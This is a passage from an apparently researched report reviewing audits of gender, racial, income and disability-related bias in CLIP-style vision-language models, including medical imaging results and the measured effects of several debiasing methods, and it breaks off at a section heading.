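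CLIP did worse on women, while BLIP-2 did worse on men. An audit of one model is therefore a poor guide to which group will get worse results from another.

### Which faces match which words

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues audited image search instead of classification. They compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in categories such as occupation, religion and criminal justice, and put each word into a caption such as "a photo of an ambitious person". For each caption, they retrieved the 100 closest faces from FairFace, the balanced collection OpenAI had also used. A picture of a face doesn't show whether the person is ambitious, so an unbiased model should return a mixed set.

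To measure how mixed the results were, they used normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}p_g\log p_g$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups and $p_g$ is the share of the 100 faces in group $g$. The score is 1 if every group has an equal share and 0 if all the faces come from one group. With two genders, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47.

The audit covered OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a version called FaceCLIP that specialises in faces, and DebiasCLIP, which Berg and colleagues had adjusted to reduce gender bias. All four showed gender and racial bias. Gender bias was strongest for occupations, and racial bias for religion, politics and education. OpenCLIP had the least racial bias of the four and the most gender bias.

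Looking at gender and race together revealed patterns that neither shows alone. More than half of OpenCLIP's top 100 faces for "homemaker" were Indian women, who would make up about 7% of an evenly mixed set. The model mostly returned White men for "CEO." "Terrorist" was the crime-related word most closely tied to Middle Eastern faces.

DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias but the most racial bias, so a developer who measured only gender bias would have recorded an improvement. In OpenAI's CLIP, words such as "ambitious" and "rich" matched East Asian faces better than White ones. DebiasCLIP associated these words much more strongly with White people, and it linked "terrorist" even more closely to Middle Eastern men.

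Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the change to the adjustment, but the two models they compared started from different image encoders. They describe their OpenAI model as ViT-B/32 and DebiasCLIP as a version of ViT-B/16, so some of the difference in racial bias may have existed before the adjustment. The result is still good evidence that a model with low gender bias can have high racial bias, which makes a single bias score unreliable.

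The method's choice of words is one reason the bias looks larger than a user might find it. In OpenCLIP, the occupation most strongly linked to women was "princess", and the one most strongly linked to men was "delivery man". A search for either should return mostly one gender, so low entropy for such words is not a fault. Berg and colleagues had used "bias" only for queries that should have nothing to do with a person's group.

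The audit also looks only at the top 100 faces out of tens of thousands, where a small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in each group's share. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores of the same width, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, that group will make up about 85% of the top thousandth, even though their scores mostly overlap. In OpenCLIP, men's average score for "ambitious" was higher than women's by about that much. This exaggeration is realistic for a search engine, since people look mainly at the first results, but it would be much weaker in a tool that classifies every picture.

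The skew can be milder in an ordinary photo collection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises an earlier test in which CLIP was used to search 1,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with gender-neutral queries. About 64% of the pictures it returned showed men. That figure also depends on how many men were in the collection, which is why a balanced set like FairFace is useful.

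### Average precision, and gaps that an average hides

Besides applying demeaning labels, a model may recognise the same object more accurately when a man is in the picture than when a woman is. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues tested this in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), using Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. They kept pictures whose labels referred only to men or only to women, and objects that appeared in at least 50 pictures of each gender, which left 25,215 pictures and 408 kinds of object. They tested CLIP ViT-B/32 and two programs that build on CLIP: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel.

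Their measure was average precision, which scores how well a model ranks pictures for one object. For "necktie", the software sorts the pictures by their similarity to the word. The researcher goes down the ranking and, at each picture that really contains a necktie, notes what share of the pictures so far contained one. The average of those shares is the average precision. In symbols, with $R$ for the number of pictures that contain the object and $k_i$ for the position of the $i$-th of them in the ranking,

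$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{k_i}$$

In an invented example, three of five pictures of men contain a necktie, and CLIP ranks those three first, second and fourth. The shares of pictures with neckties down to each of those ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is 92%. If three of five pictures of women contain a necktie and CLIP ranks them first, third and fifth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and the average precision is 76%. The gap for "necktie" is 16 percentage points.

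Hall and colleagues repeated this for all 408 objects and found large gaps in both directions. The models recognised neckties, for example, better in pictures of men. For many objects, all three models were more accurate for the same gender. But when the researchers averaged over all the objects, as published benchmarks usually do, the difference between men and women was small, because advantages for men on some objects cancelled advantages for women on others.

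The appendix of *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports results for an unmodified 2021 CLIP model on FACET, a dataset of people labelled mainly by occupation. The gap in error rates between genders averaged 9.3 points across classes but reached 48.9 for the worst class. Here too, the average understates the gap that a shop or newsroom could face if its label list included that class.

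Hall and colleagues checked whether their results depended on one dataset by comparing them with results for the same objects in COCO. For 20 objects, CLIP's gap was more than five points and favoured the same gender in both datasets. The COCO test used only 1,412 pictures, so it could confirm the larger patterns but not the result for every object.

At least part of the necktie gap came from the test's labels. Some pictures of women were labelled "necktie" because the women were wearing halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck. CLIP applied the label only to ordinary neckties, so the swimsuits counted as errors. Hair and dresses were also more prominent in pictures of one gender than the other, which affects how easy they are to recognise.

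Another weakness of average precision here is that it depends on how common the object is. A random ranking scores about 10% if a tenth of the pictures contain a necktie, but only about 2% if a fiftieth do. Neckties are presumably more common in pictures of men, so a model that spotted them equally well on everyone would still tend to score higher for men. Requiring 50 pictures from each group doesn't remove this effect, particularly as there were about twice as many pictures of men. The study is good evidence that overall averages can hide gaps, but interpreting its figure for any one object requires a closer look at the pictures.

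### Errors in the labels for gender and race

Mistakes about people are harder to find than mistakes about objects, such as the one with the swimsuits. The people in Visual Genome were not asked their gender, so Hall and colleagues inferred it from words such as "bride" or "groom" that annotators had attached to the pictures. They call the result perceived gender, and point out that this method can misgender people and leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Meta's videos are better because participants described themselves, but the skin tone labels still record "apparent" skin tone, which lighting can change on camera.

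If the errors are random, they make an audit understate the gap. Suppose a model's true accuracy is $a$ for men and $b$ for women, the groups are equally large, and a fraction $e$ of each has the wrong label. Each measured accuracy is then a mixture of the two true ones, and the measured gap is

$$\big[(1-e)a+eb\big]-\big[(1-e)b+ea\big]=(1-2e)(a-b)$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, a true gap of 20 points would measure 16.

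Annotators' errors are unlikely to be random. An annotator looking at a small or blurred figure may decide that it is a man because of the necktie. Women in neckties then drop out of the women's group, and the necktie images that remain there are unusual ones, including those with swimsuits. Because the annotator and the model rely on the same clue, the audit can overstate the gap or create one. Race labels raise the same problem with more categories. FairFace assigns each person to one of seven, even someone whose parents belong to two different ones.

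These errors matter less for very large gaps. Only a remarkable pattern of mistakes would produce Meta's difference between 72.9% and 21.6%. For a gap of five points, the level Hall and colleagues treat as practically significant, a deployer would want to know how the dataset's makers assigned people to groups.

### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

An audit can group pictures by who took them, without classifying faces. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 CLIP models on photographs by blind and low-vision people and on ordinary web images. The photographs by blind and low-vision people came from ORBIT, in which 67 people filmed 486 of their own objects with their phones, and VizWiz-Classification, which has 8,900 pictures that people took to ask an app what they showed. The web images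 came from COCO and Open Images. The team gave the models the same number of labels to choose from in each test and used between 80,000 and 100,000 images per collection.

On average, the models were 15 percentage points less accurate on the photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best model to 22.8 for the worst. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap. Massiceti and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm: a product works less well for one group of users, even if no one is insulted or refused anything.

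The collections also contain different objects, and some sets of objects are harder to tell apart than others, so the whole 15-point difference can't be attributed to who took the photos. The team therefore looked for specific causes.

CLIP recognised objects that assist blind people less often than other objects. ORBIT's videos showed 55 of these assistive objects, including guide canes, Braille note-takers and devices that beep when a cup is full. In videos showing an object alone, CLIP recognised 41.8% of the assistive objects and 58.9% of the others. In videos showing objects among clutter, it recognised 25.8% and 50.9%. Captions in three large training datasets mentioned the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than the others, which probably explains much of the difference.

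Faults in the photographs also affected accuracy. Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each fault while holding the others constant. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Fault | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Unusual viewpoint or rotation | −9 | −8 |
| Something blocking the object | −9 | −14 |
| Poor lighting | −23 | −8 |

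The effects add up, so accuracy falls further when a picture is both blurred and badly lit than when it has only one of these faults. Bad framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz, as expected, but seemed to improve it in ORBIT. ORBIT participants had started filming close to the object and then moved back, so the badly framed shots were mostly close-ups, which are easier to recognise.

The third cause was the wording of the labels. Blind people often describe things by touch, but CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when a label gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave the material ("plastic cup"). Adding the material to a label that already had the colour made the match with the picture slightly worse, so a user who describes an object more fully can get poorer results.

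The team then tried some remedies. In one, GPT-4 wrote a description of each object, and the software used the descriptions along with the names. In another, the software compared each new picture with five example pictures of every object instead of using typed labels.

| Method | Assistive objects | Other objects | Gap, object alone | Gap, in clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 25.1 |
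| GPT-4 descriptions (better version) | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| Five example pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 | 14.6 |

When the object appeared alone, five examples nearly removed the gap and raised accuracy for everything. In cluttered images, a gap of 14 to 15 points remained even with 40 examples. The method worked much less well for models trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs.

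The most effective remedy is therefore to use labelled pictures, which zero-shot classification was supposed to make unnecessary. But it takes only five pictures per object, and someone who has collected ten could use half as examples and half as a test.

The weakness also appeared in products that use CLIP as a component. Massiceti and colleagues asked the image generator DALL-E 2, which relies on CLIP's embeddings, for pictures of ten assistive objects and ten others. It drew the assistive objects correctly in 18 of 80 attempts and the others in 74 of 80. The team had chosen the objects that CLIP recognised best and worst, so these rates are illustrations rather than estimates for assistive objects in general.

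Of the audits described here, this one comes closest to real use, because people took the VizWiz pictures when they wanted an answer. But the datasets don't record what happens after a wrong answer, when a person may take another photograph, ask someone sighted, or drink from the wrong carton.

### Household income and country

People in different places also own different things, and web pictures show some homes far more than others. Dollar Street is a collection of 38,479 photographs of household items in 63 countries, each with the family's monthly income. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports that CLIP's similarity scores for these pictures tended to rise with income, though with many exceptions (the rank correlation was 0.35). In the lowest income band, about 75% of the pictures scored below 0.25, so a search tool or data filter with that cutoff would discard them even if it used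 the correct word for each item.

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) measured the accuracy on Dollar Street of SigLIP models trained for the study. Models trained only on data with English captions, the usual practice, correctly classified 29.9% of pictures from households living on up to $200 a month and 62.4% of pictures from those living on about $2,000 or more. Training on worldwide data with translated captions narrowed the gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4.

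The models also confused landmarks. An English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica of Montreal. Both answers would look reasonable to a user who doesn't know the buildings.

On ImageNet, a standard benchmark whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, the English-only models scored 70.4% and the worldwide ones 68.2%. The worldwide models scored higher on Dollar Street, so a buyer who relied on ImageNet would have chosen the wrong model for pictures like those. A developer that publishes only its ImageNet score, as NVIDIA did for NV-CLIP, doesn't show customers in Lagos or Dhaka how well the model will work on their pictures.

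Some of the models' errors on Dollar Street are debatable. Pouget and colleagues matched 96 of the collection's topics to ImageNet categories, some only approximately, and more than one label can be right for a picture. If ImageNet's category names fit the contents of rich homes better, the accuracy gap partly reflects that fit. This makes little difference to users, who still can't find an object by typing the ordinary English word for it.

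### Chest X-rays

In medicine, unequal accuracy might harm patients. CheXzero, a model for chest X-rays, started as OpenAI's CLIP and was trained further on X-rays and the reports doctors had written about them. It is no longer the general model, but doctors could still use it zero-shot, with a pair of sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" as the labels.

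Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested the model on about 859,000 X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They focused on underdiagnosis, in which the model classifies an ill person as healthy, because that can delay treatment.

One test compared CheXzero with three radiologists on a set of 666 X-rays. For three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better. But its rate of missed illness differed much more than theirs between men and women, between age groups, and between Black and White patients. On MIMIC, a much larger set from a Boston hospital, the model was most likely to give a false all-clear to women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. Among women, the false all-clear rate differed by about 20 percentage points between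 those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

Yang and colleagues looked at 48 findings in the Spanish data that the model could detect reasonably well. The gap between men and women exceeded five points for 31 of them, and the gap between young adults and people over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45.

The comparison with radiologists includes few patients. If the 666 X-rays had the same mix as the full collection they came from, only about 36 would be from Black patients and about 15 from Black women. Yet Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-206}$ for one gap between White men and Black women. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were really none.) A sample that small can't support such certainty, and the test most likely treated 1,000 random resamplings of the same X-rays as separate evidence. The MIMIC results cover far more patients, but software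 extracted the diagnoses from written reports. In the Spanish data, a 100-point age gap for breathing tubes probably arose because very few young patients had one.

Groups with more false all-clears generally had fewer false alarms, which may explain how the gap arises. This would happen if the model leaned towards "healthy" for young people, who are in fact healthy more often. The team used one cut-off for everyone, the value that worked best on a separate set of labelled X-rays. A different cut-off for each group might narrow one gap but raise the number of false alarms. Either choice requires labelled X-rays, which someone who only types in the two sentences doesn't have.

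CheXzero's embeddings also contain information about patients that doctors can't see in X-rays. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings could tell Black patients from others much better than chance, while radiologists with over ten years' experience did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suspect that this information causes the missed diagnoses, but they did not establish it. Adding the patient's group to the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

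It is also unclear whether a conventional model trained on labelled X-rays would be fairer. CheXzero had smaller gaps than one such model on the Boston data, but generally larger gaps on data from elsewhere. None of the tests involved treating patients, so they don't measure how many people would have gone without care, which depends on whether a doctor also looks at the X-ray.

### Newer models and what remains untested

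Most of these results concern OpenAI's CLIP from 2021 or models of similar age, and at least one of the problems has shrunk since. Tschannen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who developed SigLIP 2, measured how often a model links a random object, such as a car, with men rather than women. A large SigLIP model linked the objects with men more than 85% of the time. The SigLIP 2 model of the same size, whose training data the team had adjusted to reduce such bias, did so about 57% of the time. Smaller SigLIP 2 models improved less and remained about 17 to 20 points from an even split. The test covers only random objects, so it doesn't show whether SigLIP 2 still links gender with occupations or with words such as "ambitious", as the older models did.

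The accuracy gap between income groups has hardly changed. For the same pair of models, the largest gap on Dollar Street fell from 32.0 to 31.1 points, and no SigLIP 2 model in the comparison had a gap below 28 points. Overall accuracy on Dollar Street rose by about three points.

These are a developer's tests of its own model, and they leave out most of what the earlier audits measured. Tschannen and colleagues don't report whether monkey labels vary by skin tone, which faces the model retrieves for "terrorist", or how accurate it is on photographs taken by blind people. No independent audits appear to have repeated those tests on SigLIP 2, Meta CLIP 2 or commercial embedding services such as Cohere's. Customers of such a service can't assume that the old gaps either remain or have gone.

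Researchers have meanwhile turned to auditing models that write answers. *FairLens* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such models make unsupported judgements about people from their faces. It checks a model's reasoning as well as its answer, which is impossible with a CLIP-style model because it returns only a score.

Tests of general assistants can also isolate the effects of race and sex better than audits of photographs can. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex. Any consistent difference in the results therefore had to come from that description. The study found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with basic prompts, and none with prompts to reason step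 by step. CLIP's users can't apply this remedy because they can change the wording of a label but can't instruct the model to reason.

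## Whether developers can remove bias before release

If developers removed these biases before releasing a model, users would not have to audit it themselves. Developers would need a reliable method of reducing bias, and the reduction would have to last when other people write their own labels or build new systems on the model.

### Model size, data size and data source

Developers choose a model's size and training data, so the easiest remedy would be a combination that produces little bias in the first place. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared six models to see how these choices affect bias. Two were OpenAI's, trained on its private collection of 400 million image-text pairs. The other four were OpenCLIP models, trained on either 400 million or two billion of LAION's public pairs. Both families included a small image encoder (ViT-B/32) and a large one (ViT-L/14).

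Researchers ran CLIP-style models on about 11,000 FairFace portraits and on PATA, a collection of 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories. They counted how often a model chose a crime-related label for each group and calculated the relative gap between groups. In their example, a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminal, so the gap is 0.5 because Black men get the label 50% more often. For race, they averaged the gaps over all pairs of groups.

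| Model and training pairs | Gender gap, FairFace | Gender gap, PATA | Race gap, FairFace | Race gap, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP small, 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP large, 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP small, 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP small, 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP large, 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
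| OpenCLIP large, 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

In OpenAI's CLIP family, the large encoder's gender gap was about 80% smaller than the small encoder's. In OpenCLIP, the large encoder had the wider gender gap in three of four comparisons and the wider race gap in all four. Developers therefore can't assume from OpenAI's models that a larger OpenCLIP encoder will have a smaller gender gap.

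The effect of the data source is less clear, partly because the paper's abstract and table conflict. According to the abstract, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improves gender fairness and worsens racial skew. But in the table, with 400 million pairs, OpenCLIP had the wider gender gap in three of four comparisons and the narrower race gap in three of four. The table also has only one model of each kind, so it can't show how much two models of the same design, trained on the same data, would differ by chance.

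The gaps also have to be read alongside the underlying rates. On FairFace, the large CLIP model gave crime-related labels to 13% of all faces. The large OpenCLIP models gave them to 3%, but less evenly between men and women. When a label is that rare, a few faces can change a relative gap considerably.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of dataset size in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database to test 14 models trained on either 400 million or two billion image-text pairs from LAION. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, some large models trained on the larger dataset were 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would become 16.5% or 16.9%. For some smaller models, the larger dataset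 lowered the probability. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced the finding under a headline that applied it to larger datasets in general, omitting the exception for smaller models.

The two studies agree about large models. In the table above, increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion pairs widened the large OpenCLIP model's race gap on both sets of pictures, while the small model's gap widened on one and narrowed on the other. But Birhane and colleagues measure how often a group gets the label, while Al Sahili and colleagues measure how unequal the groups are. In the second study, the share of all faces given a crime-related label hardly changed when the large model had more data (3% both times on FairFace, and 8% then 7% on PATA), so the extra data seems to have changed which faces got the label more than how many did.

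Berg and colleagues found the reverse in 2022, with less bias in models trained on more data. But their training sets ranged from 5.6 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and the larger sets also came from different sources. A developer therefore can't tell from this finding what happens beyond 400 million pairs, or whether more data of the same kind would have reduced bias.

The evidence that bias depends on the choice of training data is stronger than the evidence that it depends on the quantity. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of 131 CLIP models, in which the training dataset and the method of filtering it predicted bias better than the model's design, its number of parameters or the size of the dataset. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language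 AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) finds that models trained on more data reproduced increasingly subtle versions of the snap judgements people make from faces. It concludes that general-purpose models for zero-shot use need significant dataset curation.

LAION's datasets are public, so outsiders could check them for harmful content. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports hateful text in both LAION datasets and racist classifications, particularly of Black men, by models trained on them, with both problems worse at the larger scale. Neither a bigger model nor a bigger dataset reliably reduces bias, so a developer has to measure it in each version before trying to reduce it.

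### MaxSkew, a measure of uneven search results

To score their face searches for phrases such as "a photo of a smart person", Berg and colleagues mainly used MaxSkew, which compares each group's share of the top results with the share it ought to have. For the top $k$ results, with $p_g$ for the actual share of group $g$ and $q_g$ for the desired share, it is

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_g\ \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

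If the top ten results for "smart" contain seven men and three women, and the desired share of each is half, the skew is $\ln(0.7/0.5)=0.34$ for men and $\ln(0.3/0.5)=-0.51$ for women. MaxSkew is the larger number, 0.34. An even split scores 0, and results with only one gender score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Berg and colleagues measured bias in the top 1,000 faces and averaged over many phrases. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 0.233 for gender, meaning about 63% of results came from the favoured gender. It scored 0.549 for race, which they describe as more than twice the gender bias. That comparison is misleading because the highest possible score depends on the number of groups, and is about 1.95 for seven races.

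MaxSkew ignores the order of the results within the top 1,000. A second measure, NDKL, accounts for order by comparing the actual and desired shares at every position in the ranking, with more weight on positions near the top. If a search returns fifty men followed by fifty women, and the desired split is even, MaxSkew over the hundred results is 0, but NDKL is above 0 because the men all come first.

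They also tried a test, inspired by psychologists' work on implicit bias, that compares how strongly two sets of words are associated with two groups of faces. Small changes in the wording of the queries or a different face dataset could reverse the result, so a developer relying on this test could have reported a bias towards either gender for the same model.

### Learned tokens and an adversary

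The remedy proposed by Berg and colleagues leaves CLIP's weights alone and changes the query. A text encoder first breaks a phrase into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Berg and colleagues put two extra tokens in front of the phrase. These correspond to no word, and training finds the numbers that make them useful:

1. The software puts the two tokens in front of ten queries with words such as "good", "evil", "smart" and "criminal".
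2. CLIP scores each training face against all ten queries.
3. A second, much smaller network, the adversary, receives only those ten scores and guesses whether the face is a man's or a woman's.
4. Training improves the adversary's guesses for ten batches of faces.
5. Training then adjusts the two tokens for ten batches to make the adversary's guesses worse, and the two stages alternate.

If even a well-trained adversary can't guess someone's gender from how "smart" or "criminal" their face scores, the scores carry little information about gender.

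A set of tokens that made every score identical would also defeat the adversary, but it would ruin the model. To prevent that, Berg and colleagues added CLIP's original contrastive loss, calculated on ordinary photographs with captions. With $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversary's error and $L_{\text{con}}$ for the contrastive loss, the tokens are adjusted to lower

$$L=-L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{con}}$$

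where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy counts against bias. They used 0.05.

| Training of the two tokens | MaxSkew | Caption search on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Both | 0.113 | 88.5% |

The last column shows how often the right picture was among the first five results for its caption. Training with both parts of the loss reduced MaxSkew by 52% and NDKL by 65%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 1%. Among the top 1,000 faces, the favoured gender's share fell from about 63% to 56%. The improvement on Flickr pictures is less impressive than it looks, because the contrastive part of the training used other pictures from the same collection.

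Changing more of the model worked far worse. When Berg and colleagues used the adversary to retrain parts of CLIP's encoders instead of training two tokens, MaxSkew roughly tripled to 0.688, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.5% to 6.6%. Training the tokens took only about three hours on one graphics processor. Because the tokens leave picture embeddings unchanged, a company with a million stored embeddings wouldn't need to recompute them. A host could add the tokens to every query without its customers having to do anything.

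### How far the improvement carries over

All of the figures so far come from FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 face images. These appear to be photographs of real people, since Al Sahili and colleagues describe them as cropped portraits from Flickr. Berg and colleagues seem to be mistaken in calling the faces computer-generated and crediting the dataset's "synthetic nature" with protecting privacy. Al Sahili and colleagues also write that the people pictured stated their own race, while Ghate and colleagues write that FairFace has no self-identified labels. Ghate and colleagues are more likely to be right, since a researcher who collects pictures from Flickr can't normally ask the people in them their race. If so, the adversary learned to predict how other people had classified a face.

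Berg and colleagues also tested the tokens on UTKFace, a second set of real faces, using the version without the contrastive loss. This version had cut MaxSkew by 69% on FairFace. On UTKFace it cut MaxSkew by 37% but raised NDKL by 17%, so the model improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Without the tokens, CLIP's MaxSkew was 0.034 on UTKFace, about a seventh of its score on FairFace, so the same model with the same queries could look heavily skewed or almost even depending on the faces used.

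They also repeated OpenAI's test with crime-related and non-human labels. The treated model gave crime-related labels to 14.9% of White faces, down from 26.9%, and to 1.7% of Black faces, down from 3.0%. Non-human labels became slightly more common but stayed below 1% for every group.

Before debiasing, the model gave non-human labels to 0.2% of Black faces, compared with 14.4% in OpenAI's own test. Berg and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP and put each label in the sentence "a photo of a ...", while OpenAI had not said whether it used a sentence. These differences in set-up changed the result far more than the debiasing did. A developer could honestly publish either number, but users could not predict from it what results they would get with their own labels.

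### Removing a direction from the text

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires no training or images, only a few phrases that name the unwanted attribute. For gender, the method uses the embeddings of "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" to identify gender-related directions in CLIP's embedding space, then removes those directions from every label's embedding.

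To see how this works, imagine embeddings with only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for medicine. The label "doctor" is (0.3, 0.9), a picture of a male doctor is (0.5, 0.8), and a picture of a female doctor is (−0.5, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the man a score of 0.87 and the woman 0.57. Removing the gender direction turns the label into (0, 0.9), and both pictures score 0.72. With real embeddings, the same operation is a matrix multiplication. If the columns of $A$ are the embeddings of the gender phrases, the matrix is

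$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

and $P_0\mathbf{w}$ is the cleaned version of a label's embedding $\mathbf{w}$.

A couple of phrases describe gender only roughly, so Chuang and colleagues adjust the matrix with pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The two should have nearly the same embedding once gender is gone. They look for a matrix $P$ that stays close to $P_0$ and brings the members of each pair together:

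$$\min_P\ \lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert P\mathbf{z}_i-P\mathbf{z}_j\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs, $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$ are the embeddings in a pair, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The best $P$ can be computed directly from an exact formula.

The adjustment makes a large difference on Waterbirds, a test in which some land birds appear over water and some water birds over land. An older version of CLIP correctly classified 39.6% of pictures in its worst combination of bird and background. Removing the background direction raised that to 48.1%, and adding the pairs raised it to 74.0%, with hardly any change in average accuracy.

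On faces, the method's benefit depended on the encoder. With the small ViT-B/32, it halved MaxSkew for gender, from 0.206 to 0.102, but with the large ViT-L/14 it lowered the score only slightly, from 0.206 to 0.200. For race, MaxSkew fell more with the large encoder, from 0.768 to 0.461, than with the small one, from 0.743 to 0.638.

Al Sahili and colleagues retested the projection on OpenAI's models and found a more serious problem. On FairFace, it cut the small CLIP model's gender gap for crime-related labels from 1.19 to 0.11, but the share of all faces given such a label rose from 8% to 28%. The projection made the results more equal by causing the model to label many more men and women as criminals. In the large model, the race gap fell from 5.28 to 0.98, but the gender gap rose from 0.23 to 1.09 and the share of faces given a crime-related label rose from 13% to 30%. A model that labelled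 everybody a criminal would have no gap, so developers have to report the rate as well.

They also retested Berg and colleagues' tokens on the four OpenCLIP models. On PATA, the gender gap narrowed and the race gap widened in all four models. On FairFace, the gender gap narrowed in only one. Berg and colleagues had reported that training against gender also lowered racial skew in CLIP's search results by about 40%, but that doesn't seem to hold for crime labels in other models. The So-B-IT audit had also found high racial bias in Berg and colleagues' treated model. The retest's table of treated models repeats some figures from one model to another, which suggests copying errors, so its general pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

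Some queries also mention gender on purpose, so a shop that removed the gender direction from every search would get worse results for "women's boots". Al Sahili and colleagues also tested SANER, a newer method that changes only phrases that don't specify a gender. It often reduced racial bias, but no method was best on every measure.

### Editing the image encoder

Changing only the text may leave much of CLIP's gender bias in place, because the image embeddings stay the same. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained one encoder at a time on portraits that went against gender stereotypes, then tested how accurately CLIP matched people at work to the right gender. In images of two people, the original model's accuracy gap between men and women was 30 percentage points. Retraining the text encoder reduced it to 17, and retraining the image encoder reduced it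 to 8. For PaliGemma 2, a model that writes text about images, they found more bias on the text side, so a developer can't assume that the same encoder is the main source of bias in every model.

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) edit the image encoder without retraining it. The encoder cuts a picture into small squares and processes them in layers, each with several attention heads that combine information from different squares. The final embedding is a sum that includes a contribution from every head, so researchers can calculate how far each head pushes a picture towards a label.

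Yeo and colleagues look for the heads responsible for a gender bias using pictures that go against the model's stereotype, such as women in jobs it associates with men. They compare the pictures the model gets wrong with those it gets right, and pick out the heads that matter more in the wrong answers. They then replace each of those heads' output with its average over the whole dataset, so it is the same for every picture and can no longer favour one gender. For classification, they also strengthen the heads that help identify the right class.

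Researchers tested two methods of reducing bias on three sizes of OpenCLIP, using generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. In the ten occupations with the largest gender gaps, the first method reduced the average gap in accuracy from 74 points to 10 for the smallest model and from 68 to 27 for the largest. The second, the projection method, reduced the same gaps to 36 and 33. Averaged over all the occupations, the two methods did about equally well.

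Yeo and colleagues then kept the settings they had found on occupations and searched FairFace for words such as "evil" and "smart". The table shows MaxSkew for gender.

| OpenCLIP model | Unchanged | Projection | Edited heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.313 | 0.238 | 0.168 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.301 | 0.214 | 0.262 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.133 | 0.178 | 0.120 |

Editing heads worked better on the smallest model, and projection worked better on the middle one. On the largest, which had the least skew to begin with, projection increased the skew. The test was hard for both methods because neither had been adjusted for these words, but a developer who repairs a model before release faces the same difficulty, since users will type words the developer never tried.

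### Google's change to the training data

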